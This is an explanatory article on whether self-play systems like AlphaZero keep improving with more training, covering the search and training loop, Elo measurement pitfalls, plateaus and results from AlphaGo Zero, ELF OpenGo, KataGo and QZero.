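# Autonomous learning in AI: whether systems like AlphaZero keep improving with more training, and what follows

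## What autonomous learning means

In artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous learning is improvement that continues for as long as training does, without new data or guidance from people. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero began with random moves, knew only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of playing against itself. Does a system like this keep getting better if it trains for longer, and does the answer carry over from board games to mathematics, programming and AI systems that work in ordinary language?

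This use of the term follows Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience. In a 2023 forum comment, Byrnes summed up AlphaZero's training as "the longer you train, the better the model weights", where the weights are the numbers that store what the program has learned. He repeated the line in a 2025 essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, whose title refers to a feared sudden jump in AI abilities. He compares AlphaZero to a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics than they took in, even without new books or results from outside, and Byrnes sees no point at which more time would stop helping.

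The comparison is imperfect. Chess and Go are finite games, so each has a level of perfect play, meaning play that always secures the best result the rules allow, and no amount of training can lift a program above it. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling in mathematics. Mathematicians also judge their own arguments, whereas AlphaZero's training depends on software that detects checkmate. Byrnes himself notes that people built modern mathematics without any program to check their proofs. In 2023 he thought that language models had nothing like AlphaZero's capacity for autonomous learning, and he suggested that AI progress could speed up abruptly once they gained it. By 2025 he accepted that proof-checking software had given AI a version of this capacity in mathematics, though not in law, business or moral philosophy, where no such checker exists.

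### Networks, weights and self-play

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and a forecast of the game's result, called the value. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs improve. Everything the network has permanently learned is stored in the weights, so if they stop changing, the network will compute the same outputs from the same position no matter how many games it plays.

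Training needs a standard for what makes one output better than another. In supervised learning, the standard comes from examples, often made by people. Researchers first trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, as Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* recounts. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a score, and adjusts its weights so that actions leading to high scores become more likely. AlphaGo then learned this way too, by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and started by placing stones at random. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, who had no part in the work, told Nautilus that this mattered because a program that learns to imitate people can at best imitate people.

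Self-play is training on games that a system plays against itself. It removes the need for human games because each game provides new positions and a result to learn from, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. No scientist had found hand-written rules of thumb that worked for a game as subtle as Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so a program had to learn from either records of human games or self-play. AlphaZero extended self-play from Go to chess and shogi, using one design for all three.

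Self-play requires a lot of computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for AlphaZero includes generating the games. Generating them took a large part of the compute, with DeepMind using 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and only 64, of a newer generation, to adjust the network. Test-time compute is the computation the finished program uses to choose a single move. AlphaZero uses it for tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

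A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is also a neural network, but its training starts from a vast body of text that people wrote. It learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before. This is much closer to the first stage of AlphaGo's training than to AlphaZero's. But developers now add reinforcement learning afterwards, and much of the argument over autonomous learning is about how much that can improve the model.

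### Measuring improvement

To say that a player has improved, one needs a scale. Research on game programs mostly uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, gives the standard formula, which for the higher-rated player comes to:

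expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A rating gap of 200 points gives the higher-rated player about 76%, and a gap of 500 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600.

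The formula doesn't predict how many of the games will be draws. A score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws with no losses. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. It never lost, but its score was 64%, which corresponds to a gap of only 100 points. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale compared with shogi or Go. Draws have also caused problems for ratings in human correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that its author was invited by the game's international federation to replace an Elo-based system that had struggled to extract information from draws. At the highest ratings in the paper's data, draws were close to inevitable.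 A flat Elo curve near the top of chess may therefore mean that learning has stopped, or that the remaining differences in skill no longer decide games.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes two further limits of Elo. Ratings are relative, so adding the same number to everyone's rating changes nothing, and a rating means little unless you know who the opponents were. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and a program can in principle gain rating points against its own earlier versions while staying weak against a style of play it has never faced.

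### Three meanings of "keeps improving"

People who say that AlphaZero keeps improving with more compute may mean any of three things, each of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that the same network gets stronger the longer it trains. The second is that larger networks, given more training compute, end up stronger than smaller ones. The third is that a finished network plays better when it has more time per move.

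Jones's experiments show them side by side. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board, and he varied the sizes of the board and the network. In each run, strength stayed near random play, climbed, and then levelled off at a plateau, where more compute brought little or no gain. But when Jones took the best result from any network at each level of compute, strength kept rising past the points where individual runs had levelled off, until the best programs matched perfect play. He then let finished networks search more positions before each move, without changing their weights. This also made them substantially stronger, up to a point.

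The published record on AlphaZero itself is less complete. Silver and colleagues plotted strength against training steps and, separately, against thinking time, but they used the same network architecture throughout unless they said otherwise, so their curves do not show how a larger network would have performed. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) addresses this gap, noting that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with very little improvement late on. If the pattern found in its experiments on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, also holds for chess, shogi and Go, then networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. This is a large assumption, as the paper acknowledges, because the big games differ from the small ones in much more than size. Still, a flat curve for one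 network is weak evidence about the method as a whole.

Only the claim about longer training describes autonomous learning in the strict sense. People decide whether to use a larger network, and extra thinking time doesn't by itself change the weights. Thinking time can contribute to learning if the system uses the search results to update its weights, as AlphaZero does during training.

### What the term leaves out

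Language models have improved enormously from one generation to the next, but mostly because companies built larger networks, gathered more text and found better ways to train. No single network became the next generation by running for longer. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes an assembly line in which engineers collect the data, design the scoring and run the training stages in order, so that the learning is "outsourced" to human experts. The paper's idea of autonomous learning is broader than Byrnes's. It starts from the child, who chooses what to attend to, when to watch and when to try things out, and who keeps learning from the world while acting in it. By that standard, deployed AI models learn essentially nothing. AlphaZero would also fall well short, since it never chooses what to study.

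Autonomous learning also differs from AI that does AI research. A language model that writes training code or designs experiments may help produce a better successor without any change to its own weights. AlphaZero's weights improved over hundreds of thousands of training steps, but it had no part in improving the algorithm that changed them. Autonomous learning and AI-driven research could reinforce each other, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

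A chatbot's use of what it has read or written during a conversation is easy to mistake for autonomous learning. A language model works from its weights and from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a user explains an unfamiliar notation in the conversation, the model will often apply it correctly. But the model has no way to transfer what is in the window to its weights, as *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out, so by default the next conversation starts with no memory of the last. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Continual learning is broader than autonomous learning because the new material may come from people.

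In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and the discussion below it, Byrnes argues that longer context windows and better note-taking will not fill the gap, as some people hope. He imagines training a language model on text from which every trace of linear algebra has been removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Almost every sentence in the book would connect one unfamiliar concept to another. Because the model's weights do not change as it reads, it would have to interpret the same unfamiliar sentences from scratch each time it produced a word, and any notes it wrote would be more text of the same kind. A human student would also be lost at first, but after some months her brain would have changed and the sentences would make sense. Byrnes predicts that the model would never be able to build on the textbook, though nobody had run the experiment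 when he wrote.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that a model could write explanatory notes suited to its own way of processing text, and that reinforcement learning could teach it which notes help. Such notes might eventually achieve much of what changing the weights does, the commenter argued, while granting that current models are bad at this. Experiments could settle the disagreement, but autonomous learning can be defined without them. AlphaZero's gains persist from one game to the next without reminders, and an improvement that disappears when the conversation ends does not count as autonomous learning.

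### What people still supply

"Without guidance from people" describes what happens once training is under way, but people contribute a good deal before then. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into AlphaZero. They gave the program the complete rules, which it uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The network's inputs and outputs follow the grid of the board. The typical number of legal moves in each game sets the amount of random noise that pushes the program to try unlikely moves, and chess and shogi games that run too long count as draws. The list includes nothing about how to play well, such as opening theory or values for the pieces.

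People also wrote the learning algorithm and chose its settings. They set the size of the network, the number of simulated lines of play behind each move in training (800), the number of training steps (700,000), and the points at which the weight changes should become smaller. They also picked the games and trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each one.

Of all these contributions, the scoring matters most. Byrnes traces AlphaZero's success to its built-in chess simulator and checkmate detector, which can determine the result of every finished game without error, however many games training requires. A programmer can write that detector for chess in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to write one for a business plan or a legal argument.

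## How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero's training is a loop. The program plays games against itself, using its current network and a search to choose moves, and records every position. It then adjusts the network's weights to better predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games, and plays the next games with the adjusted network. No step needs a person, so the loop can run for as long as computing power is available. It makes the program stronger only if the search chooses better moves than the network would alone.

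### From a position to a training example

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands now and where it stood over the last few moves. It outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The network also outputs a value between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

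The program chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the most probable move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position, follows moves through the tree, and stops at the first position the tree doesn't contain. The network evaluates this new position, and the program includes this value in the running average of each move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the program uses the true result instead of the network's forecast.

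After 800 simulations, the program converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities, so a move with 400 visits gets 50%. In training games it picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which keeps the games varied, while in matches it plays the move with the most visits. It then chooses Black's reply by running another search with the same network, and play continues until the game ends under the rules, with a win, draw or loss scored as +1, 0 or −1. Each position then becomes a training example made up of the board, the search's move probabilities, and the final result from the viewpoint of the player to move.

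### Which moves the search examines

At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c · P · √(parent visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P is the move's prior, the probability that the network gave it before any search. "Visits" counts the simulations that have tried the move, and "parent visits" counts those that have passed through the position where the choice arises. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The rule comes from the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who note that it favours these moves at first and moves with high values in the long run.

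To illustrate the rule, suppose a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. Every simulation through A returns −0.2, and every simulation through B returns +0.4. Let c be 1, and let an unvisited move have Q = 0. The parent count starts at 1 because it includes the evaluation of the position itself. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) write AlphaZero's rule with this extra 1 in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Without it, both bonuses would be zero at the first simulation, and the priors would have no effect.

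In the first simulation, A scores 0 + 0.7 × √1 / 1 = 0.70 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30, so the program tries A. Now A has one visit and an average of −0.2. In the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × √2 / 2 = 0.29 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42, so the program tries B. The remaining steps follow in the same way:

| Simulation | Parent visits | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Total visits (A, B) |
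|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.42 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 | B | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.57 | A | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.58 | B | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.56 | B | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | B | 2, 6 |

A ends with two of the eight visits and B with six, so the training target is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The network had preferred A by more than two to one, but eight simulations reversed that preference. If the search continued to 800 simulations, A's share would fall to about 4%.

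The two scores stay close together because each visit shrinks the bonus of the move that was ahead. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), each move's share of visits approaches its probability under the policy that makes all the scores equal. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that, for AlphaZero, this policy maximises the expected value of the move minus a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty weakens as simulations accumulate. A short search therefore moves the policy only part of the way from the priors toward the highest-valued move, which is sensible when a few evaluations could be wrong.

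In a real search the values change. If Black has a strong reply to B, later simulations will find it and B's average will drop. Traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass the value of a single line up the tree, so the largest misjudgement in a subtree can decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages the values in a subtree, which Silver and colleagues suggest lets the network's errors partly cancel out.

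### How the weights change

Training compares the network's outputs with the recorded example by means of a loss, a number that is lower when the outputs fit better:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. A forecast of 0.1 in a game that the player went on to win gives a squared error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. One result is weak evidence about a position, but over millions of games the forecast that minimizes this error is the average result. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40%, the best forecast for them is 0.2.

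In the second term, π is the list of move probabilities from the search and p is the network's list. The dot means to multiply each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p and add up the products. In the example above, where the network output 0.7 and 0.3 and the target was 0.25 and 0.75, this term equals 0.99. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's output matched the target.

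In the last term, θ stands for all the weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This term discourages very large weights, which tend to fit accidents of the training data. The constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is unrelated to the c in the search rule. The program adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. At each training step, it calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss across 4,096 positions, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

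### Why copying the search improves the network

AlphaZero avoids the usual limit of imitation because its teacher is its own network combined with a search, which gets stronger as the network improves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the same method independently of DeepMind in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search that finds good moves for one position at a time. The apprentice is a fast network that learns to predict the expert's moves and generalises to positions the expert never examined. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert better.

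Their experiments on Hex, a connection game, measured both halves of the cycle. They trained a network on the choices of a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. After 400,000 examples, the network, without searching, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When they used the network to supply priors for the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each search about twice as slow, but the extra time alone can't explain the gain, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentices comfortably beat the experts that had taught earlier apprentices.

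Anthony and colleagues also tested what the apprentice should copy. One network learned only which move the search finally chose, and another learned the share of visits the search gave each move, as AlphaZero does. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and the visit shares contain that information.

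Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger at Go. Its raw network, playing its most probable move each time, had an Elo rating of 3,055, according to Silver and colleagues. With a search of five seconds per move, the same program was rated 5,185. Each round of training transfers part of this advantage into the network's weights, and the next search uses the updated network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, found that MuZero played the video game Ms. Pac-Man better with search than without it throughout training. The network therefore always had stronger play to learn from.

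### When the gain is certain

In the two-move example, a player who follows the network's priors can expect an average value of 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.02, while one who follows the visit shares can expect 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.25. Researchers call a procedure that reliably produces such gains a policy improvement operator. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a procedure whose new policy does at least as well as the old one from every position, and better from at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. If every search met this standard and the network copied it exactly, the network could stop improving only once it played perfectly.

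AlphaZero's search does not always choose better moves than the network alone, as Danihelka and colleagues explain. Their example is a simplified search that examines only the moves with the highest priors. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The network alone plays the good move a fifth of the time and averages 0.2. A search limited to two simulations tries only the first two moves and averages 0, so training the network on that search would make it worse.

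Their remedy, Gumbel AlphaZero, starts by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's logit, a score on a logarithmic scale that the network converts into a probability. The move with the highest total, X, is then exactly a random draw from the network's policy. The program examines X and a few runners-up, adds to each total a bonus that rises with the move's value, and plays the new leader, Y. Y cannot have a lower value than X, because it would then have a smaller bonus as well as a smaller original total, and could not have overtaken X. Every choice is therefore at least as good as the one the network would have made with the same random numbers, and so is the average choice.

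The proof assumes that the search evaluates moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) likewise lists reliable value estimates and correct backups (the averaging of values up the tree) among the assumptions behind the guarantee. A network still in training supplies only estimates, so no actual run has a guarantee at every step. In practice, the method still helps when searches are short. On a small Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With hundreds of simulations, the original method works well, and the Gumbel version mainly matched it on full-size Go and chess.

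In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) studied a modified tree search for problems with one decision-maker. They proved that if the value estimates at the edge of the tree are wrong by at most some amount, the search's estimate for the starting position is wrong by at most a fraction of that amount, plus an error that shrinks as simulations increase. A learner that spreads these better estimates to all positions can start the next round with smaller errors. Self-play seems to improve in a similar way, with reliable values appearing first near the end of the game, where simulations reach real results, and then spreading back towards the opening.

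The learner in that proof needs a very large number of samples. For a problem with d dimensions, the number grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4), where ε is the acceptable error. With only ten dimensions, halving the error would take about 16,000 times as many samples. This learner just looks up the nearest example it has seen, and a Go board has 361 points, so AlphaZero's success must depend heavily on how well neural networks generalise on such boards. There is no comparable proof for that generalisation. As *Learning to Play* notes, a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning is still future work.

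### When the loop stalls

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the search plays than the current network and how closely the next network matches the search. More games won't help if the search plays no better than the current network, or if the next network fails to match the search.

When the search returns the same probabilities that the network gave it, the second term of the loss is at its minimum and no longer changes the weights. This happens at perfect play, but it can also happen well before. Suppose a winning move has a prior of 0.001 and the only alternative has a steady average value of 0.1. With c = 1, the winning move's score before it is tried is 0.001 × √(parent visits), which is still below 0.03 after 800 simulations. The program would need more than 10,000 simulations to try the move once. Training on a search that never visits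 the move would lower its prior further.

For this reason, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add random noise to the priors at the start of each search in training. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise makes up a quarter of the adjusted prior, so any legal move has some chance of being tried, and the search can still reject it if its value is poor. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can also spoil a policy that was already optimal. Anthony and colleagues used an exploration bonus that makes the search try every move from the starting position at least once. Neither method helps with a strong continuation many moves deep, which the search may miss if the early moves look bad.

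Learning can also fail when the network cannot copy the search accurately. A network with too few weights, or the wrong structure, cannot reproduce everything the search works out, and may get one kind of position right only by getting another wrong. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to copy tree search on Atari video games, in which the network still performed well below the search after training on 800,000 examples. In such a case, the search keeps finding better moves, but the network never learns them.

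Both failures look like a plateau. One can tell them apart by having the finished program play with search against the same program without it. If the version with search still wins easily, search is finding better moves that the network is failing to learn. If search adds nothing, it can no longer improve on the network's moves with that amount of computation.

### What the game supplies

Board games have three built-in advantages for this loop. One is an exact simulator, which lets the program try a move, take it back and try another, hundreds of times before each real move. A mistake during the search harms nobody and leaves the real position unchanged.

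Another reason AlphaZero can learn from its own games is that each game's final score is certain. Silver and colleagues generated 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second, and no person had to judge any of them. Because the score depends only on the rules, even a stronger player can't find a way to get a winning score without winning.

Self-play also gives the learner an opponent that is always at its own level. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game, so the results wouldn't show which of its moves were better. An expert who played only beginners would have the same problem, because it would always win. When both sides use the same network, either can win, and small differences in move quality can decide the game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as learning from the strongest player in the world,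 which was AlphaGo itself.

The simulator is easier to replace than the score. In its search, MuZero uses a model learned from experience, rather than the rules, to predict the features of the game that matter for planning. It played as well as AlphaZero, but it still had to learn from real games with real results.

### Testing each new network

Training does not always improve the network, and a weaker network will produce weaker games for the next round of training. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero tested its latest network every 1,000 training steps in 400 matches against the best one so far. The latest network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of those matches. Silver and colleagues chose this margin so that a network would not take over by luck alone.

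Over 400 games, a challenger exactly as strong as the champion would pass only about one time in 50. But the test also rejects many networks that have improved. A network 20 Elo points stronger should win about 53% of its games, yet it would pass less than one time in five. The challenger keeps training, so the gain is not lost, but the older network keeps generating the self-play games until the challenger's lead is large enough for the test to detect.

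AlphaZero dropped the promotion test. It continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest weights. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero in 61% of games, according to the final version of the AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018). The match shows that the loop can work without the test, but not that continuous updating is better, because the programs also differed in other ways. Repeated AlphaZero runs reached similar strength, and Anthony and colleagues also found promotion tests unnecessary in Hex.

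One reason may be that a temporary dip affects only part of the training data. AlphaGo Zero drew its examples from the most recent 500,000 games, and AlphaZero kept its predecessor's settings except where the paper lists a change. A few thousand poor games among 500,000 would have a limited effect before better ones replaced them.

### Learning Go without search

AlphaZero relies on search to improve, but other methods are possible. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, presented QZero, a program from the Chinese company NetEase that learned Go from self-play without tree search. They trained it for five months on seven graphics processors. One generated the games and six adjusted the network, whereas AlphaZero used most of its hardware to generate games because each move required a search.

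QZero's network gives each move a number that estimates how well the game will go after it. The program turns these numbers into probabilities, plays a move, and stores what happened in a memory of 150 million moves. To train, it draws a stored move and looks at the position that followed. If the game ended there, the target for the move is the actual score. Otherwise, the target is the negative of the network's current estimate for the opponent from the new position, with a small adjustment that rewards varied play. Information about the final result therefore passes back one move at a time, over a great many updates, whereas AlphaZero's search looks many moves ahead at once.

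The difference from search may be smaller than it seems. Oren and colleagues treat a memory of past moves as an implicit model of the game, and repeated training on that memory as a kind of planning. In both programs, the network's training target for a position contains information from later in the game.

In three attempts to start training QZero, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered, because the targets came from an untrained network. Liu and Wang then added an opening stage in which the network learned directly from the final results of games, and all three attempts with this stage succeeded. This fits the importance of the certain score, because without real results at the start, QZero was only learning to match its own outputs.

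After five months, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang put at roughly 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network playing without search, at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network, also without search, was about 1,000 points stronger than QZero, and top human professionals are around 3,600 to 3,800. QZero plays at the level of a strong amateur, which is impressive for the hardware, but its results do not show that learning without search can reach superhuman strength in Go.

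Liu and Wang also report that the program was still improving steadily when they stopped. However, they measured this by adding up its win rates against its earlier versions, and the total could rise simply because there were more earlier versions to play. The run also involved some human guidance. They adjusted the settings frequently during the first two months and held them constant only for the last three. They also designed the score to give extra credit for winning by a larger margin, so that the program would keep trying to score points after a game was decided. They leave open whether search or this kind of learning gains more strength from the same amount of compute.

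## What happened when such programs were trained for longer

AlphaZero's training loop has no natural stopping point, but a long run costs a great deal of computation, and few groups have paid for one. DeepMind published results for AlphaGo Zero after 3 days and after 40 days, and for AlphaZero after runs of between nine hours and 13 days. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, described Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program that volunteers are still training. These are the main runs in Go:

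| Run | Length | Self-play data | Final network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 3 days | 4.9 million games | 20 blocks | undisclosed |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 40 days | 29 million games | 40 blocks | undisclosed |
| AlphaZero | 13 days | 140 million games | 20 blocks | 5,000 TPUs to play games |
| ELF OpenGo | 16 days | 20 million games | 20 blocks | 2,000 GPUs to play games |
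| KataGo g104 | 19 days | 4.2 million games | 20 blocks | up to 28 GPUs |
| KataGo g170 | 157 days | 1.2 billion positions | 40 blocks | about 46 GPUs |
| KataGo kata1 | since November 2020 | 106 million games | transformer | volunteers' computers |

A block is a group of layers in the network. A network with more blocks has more weights and takes longer to evaluate a position. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

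The later programs are mostly stronger, but the runs differ in several ways at once. More training, a larger network, smaller weight changes late in the run, and a better training method can each make a program stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero

According to Silver and colleagues, the short run took 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days, the program beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis make clear that the 3-day program achieved this result, though some summaries credit the 40-day program.

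DeepMind then restarted training from random play with a network twice as deep. After 40 days, the new program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a successor to AlphaGo Lee that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

The long run was therefore a separate experiment. It produced about six times as many games as the short run, and each evaluation by its deeper network took about twice as much arithmetic, so self-play used roughly 12 times as much computation. DeepMind reported no 40-day result for the 20-block network, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra games and how much from the larger network. The 100–0 score shows only that the gap is large.

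### AlphaZero

In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of a 9-hour run. In shogi, it passed Elmo, the champion program, after about 2 hours of a 12-hour run. The rating curves that Silver and colleagues published climb steeply at first and flatten well before the last of the 700,000 training steps.

Draws make the chess curve hard to interpret. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, reported in the final paper by Silver and colleagues, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score was 57%, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. Draws may therefore account for part of the flattening in chess.

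The shape of the curves also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. With large steps, the network learns quickly, but its weights keep overshooting their best values. Smaller steps let the weights settle but slow later learning. DeepMind started AlphaZero at a rate of 0.2 and divided it by ten three times during training. A rise in the curve just after a cut may come from the weights settling rather than from new knowledge of the game.

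The two versions of the AlphaZero paper give different figures for Go. In a post to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noted that the training time had risen from 34 hours to 13 days and the number of games from 21 million to 140 million, while the number of steps stayed at 700,000. Yamashita asked whether this was a misprint. The time AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee also rose, from 8 hours to 30, although the number of steps fell from 165,000 to 74,000. If each run played a constant number of games per step, the first passed AlphaGo Lee after about 5 million games and the second after about 15 million, so the second run learned less from each game, though more from each step.

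The second version of AlphaZero trained on nearly seven times as many games as the first, with little visible difference in its results against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero. The first version won 60 of 100 games, and the second won 61% under slower time controls. However, the result of a 100-game match is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

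AlphaZero also never played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Zero for "100 times this length of time" and did not reproduce this effort in the AlphaZero work. "This length of time" refers to the 8 hours AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee, and 40 days is 120 times that. Measured by positions, AlphaGo Zero's long run involved only about 2.2 times as much training as AlphaZero's full run. AlphaGo Zero took 3.1 million steps of 2,048 positions each, while AlphaZero took 700,000 steps of 4,096.

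### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's run shows in more detail what happens late in training. Throughout training, Tian and colleagues tested the network against a fixed opponent, an earlier prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They also measured how often the network's preferred move matched the professional's move in 1,000 professional games.

The share of the network's moves that matched a professional's levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, which Facebook AI (2019) put at less than a tenth of the total training. Its playing strength kept rising. The network drew level with the prototype after about a million steps and won 60% of games against it by the end of training, at 1.5 million. This is good evidence that a program can keep learning from self-play after it would have little more to learn from human games.

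Strength rose and fell from one saved network to the next, even after Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate. They released the network from step 1.29 million, which they estimated was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. The 60% win rate at the end of the run corresponds to only about 70 points.

They trained for 500,000 steps at each of three learning rates, cutting the rate to a tenth each time. From the win rates, they judged that 250,000 steps at each rate could have produced similar strength. They then cut the rate a third time and continued to 2 million steps, but the network barely improved and training became unstable. They suggest that the network may have reached its limit, or that such small weight changes may have produced a series of nearly identical networks, whose games had too little variety for the network to learn anything new.

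Doubling the number of simulations per move still made the final program about 200 Elo points stronger. The test described earlier for distinguishing types of plateau implies that the search could still find better moves, but the network was failing to learn them. Tian and colleagues concluded that the network's capacity was limiting the program's strength.

### Ratings among a program's own versions

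ELF OpenGo also showed how self-play ratings can exaggerate progress. Tian and colleagues calculated a rating by playing each saved network against the previous one and adding up the rating gaps. This total rises whenever a network beats its predecessor, even if it has become worse against older versions.

The total also depends on how many versions one includes. Suppose that network B scores 64% against network A, and network C scores 64% against B. Each result corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so the chain places C 200 points above A and predicts a score of 76% for C against A. If C actually scores 70%, the direct gap is only 147 points, so including B has inflated the total by 53 points.

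In ELF OpenGo's training, comparing networks every 25,000 steps gave higher ratings than comparing them every 50,000. Tian and colleagues also tried Nash averaging, which rates each network against a mixture of all the versions, weighted to be as hard to beat as possible. This showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the ratings added up from successive comparisons had missed.

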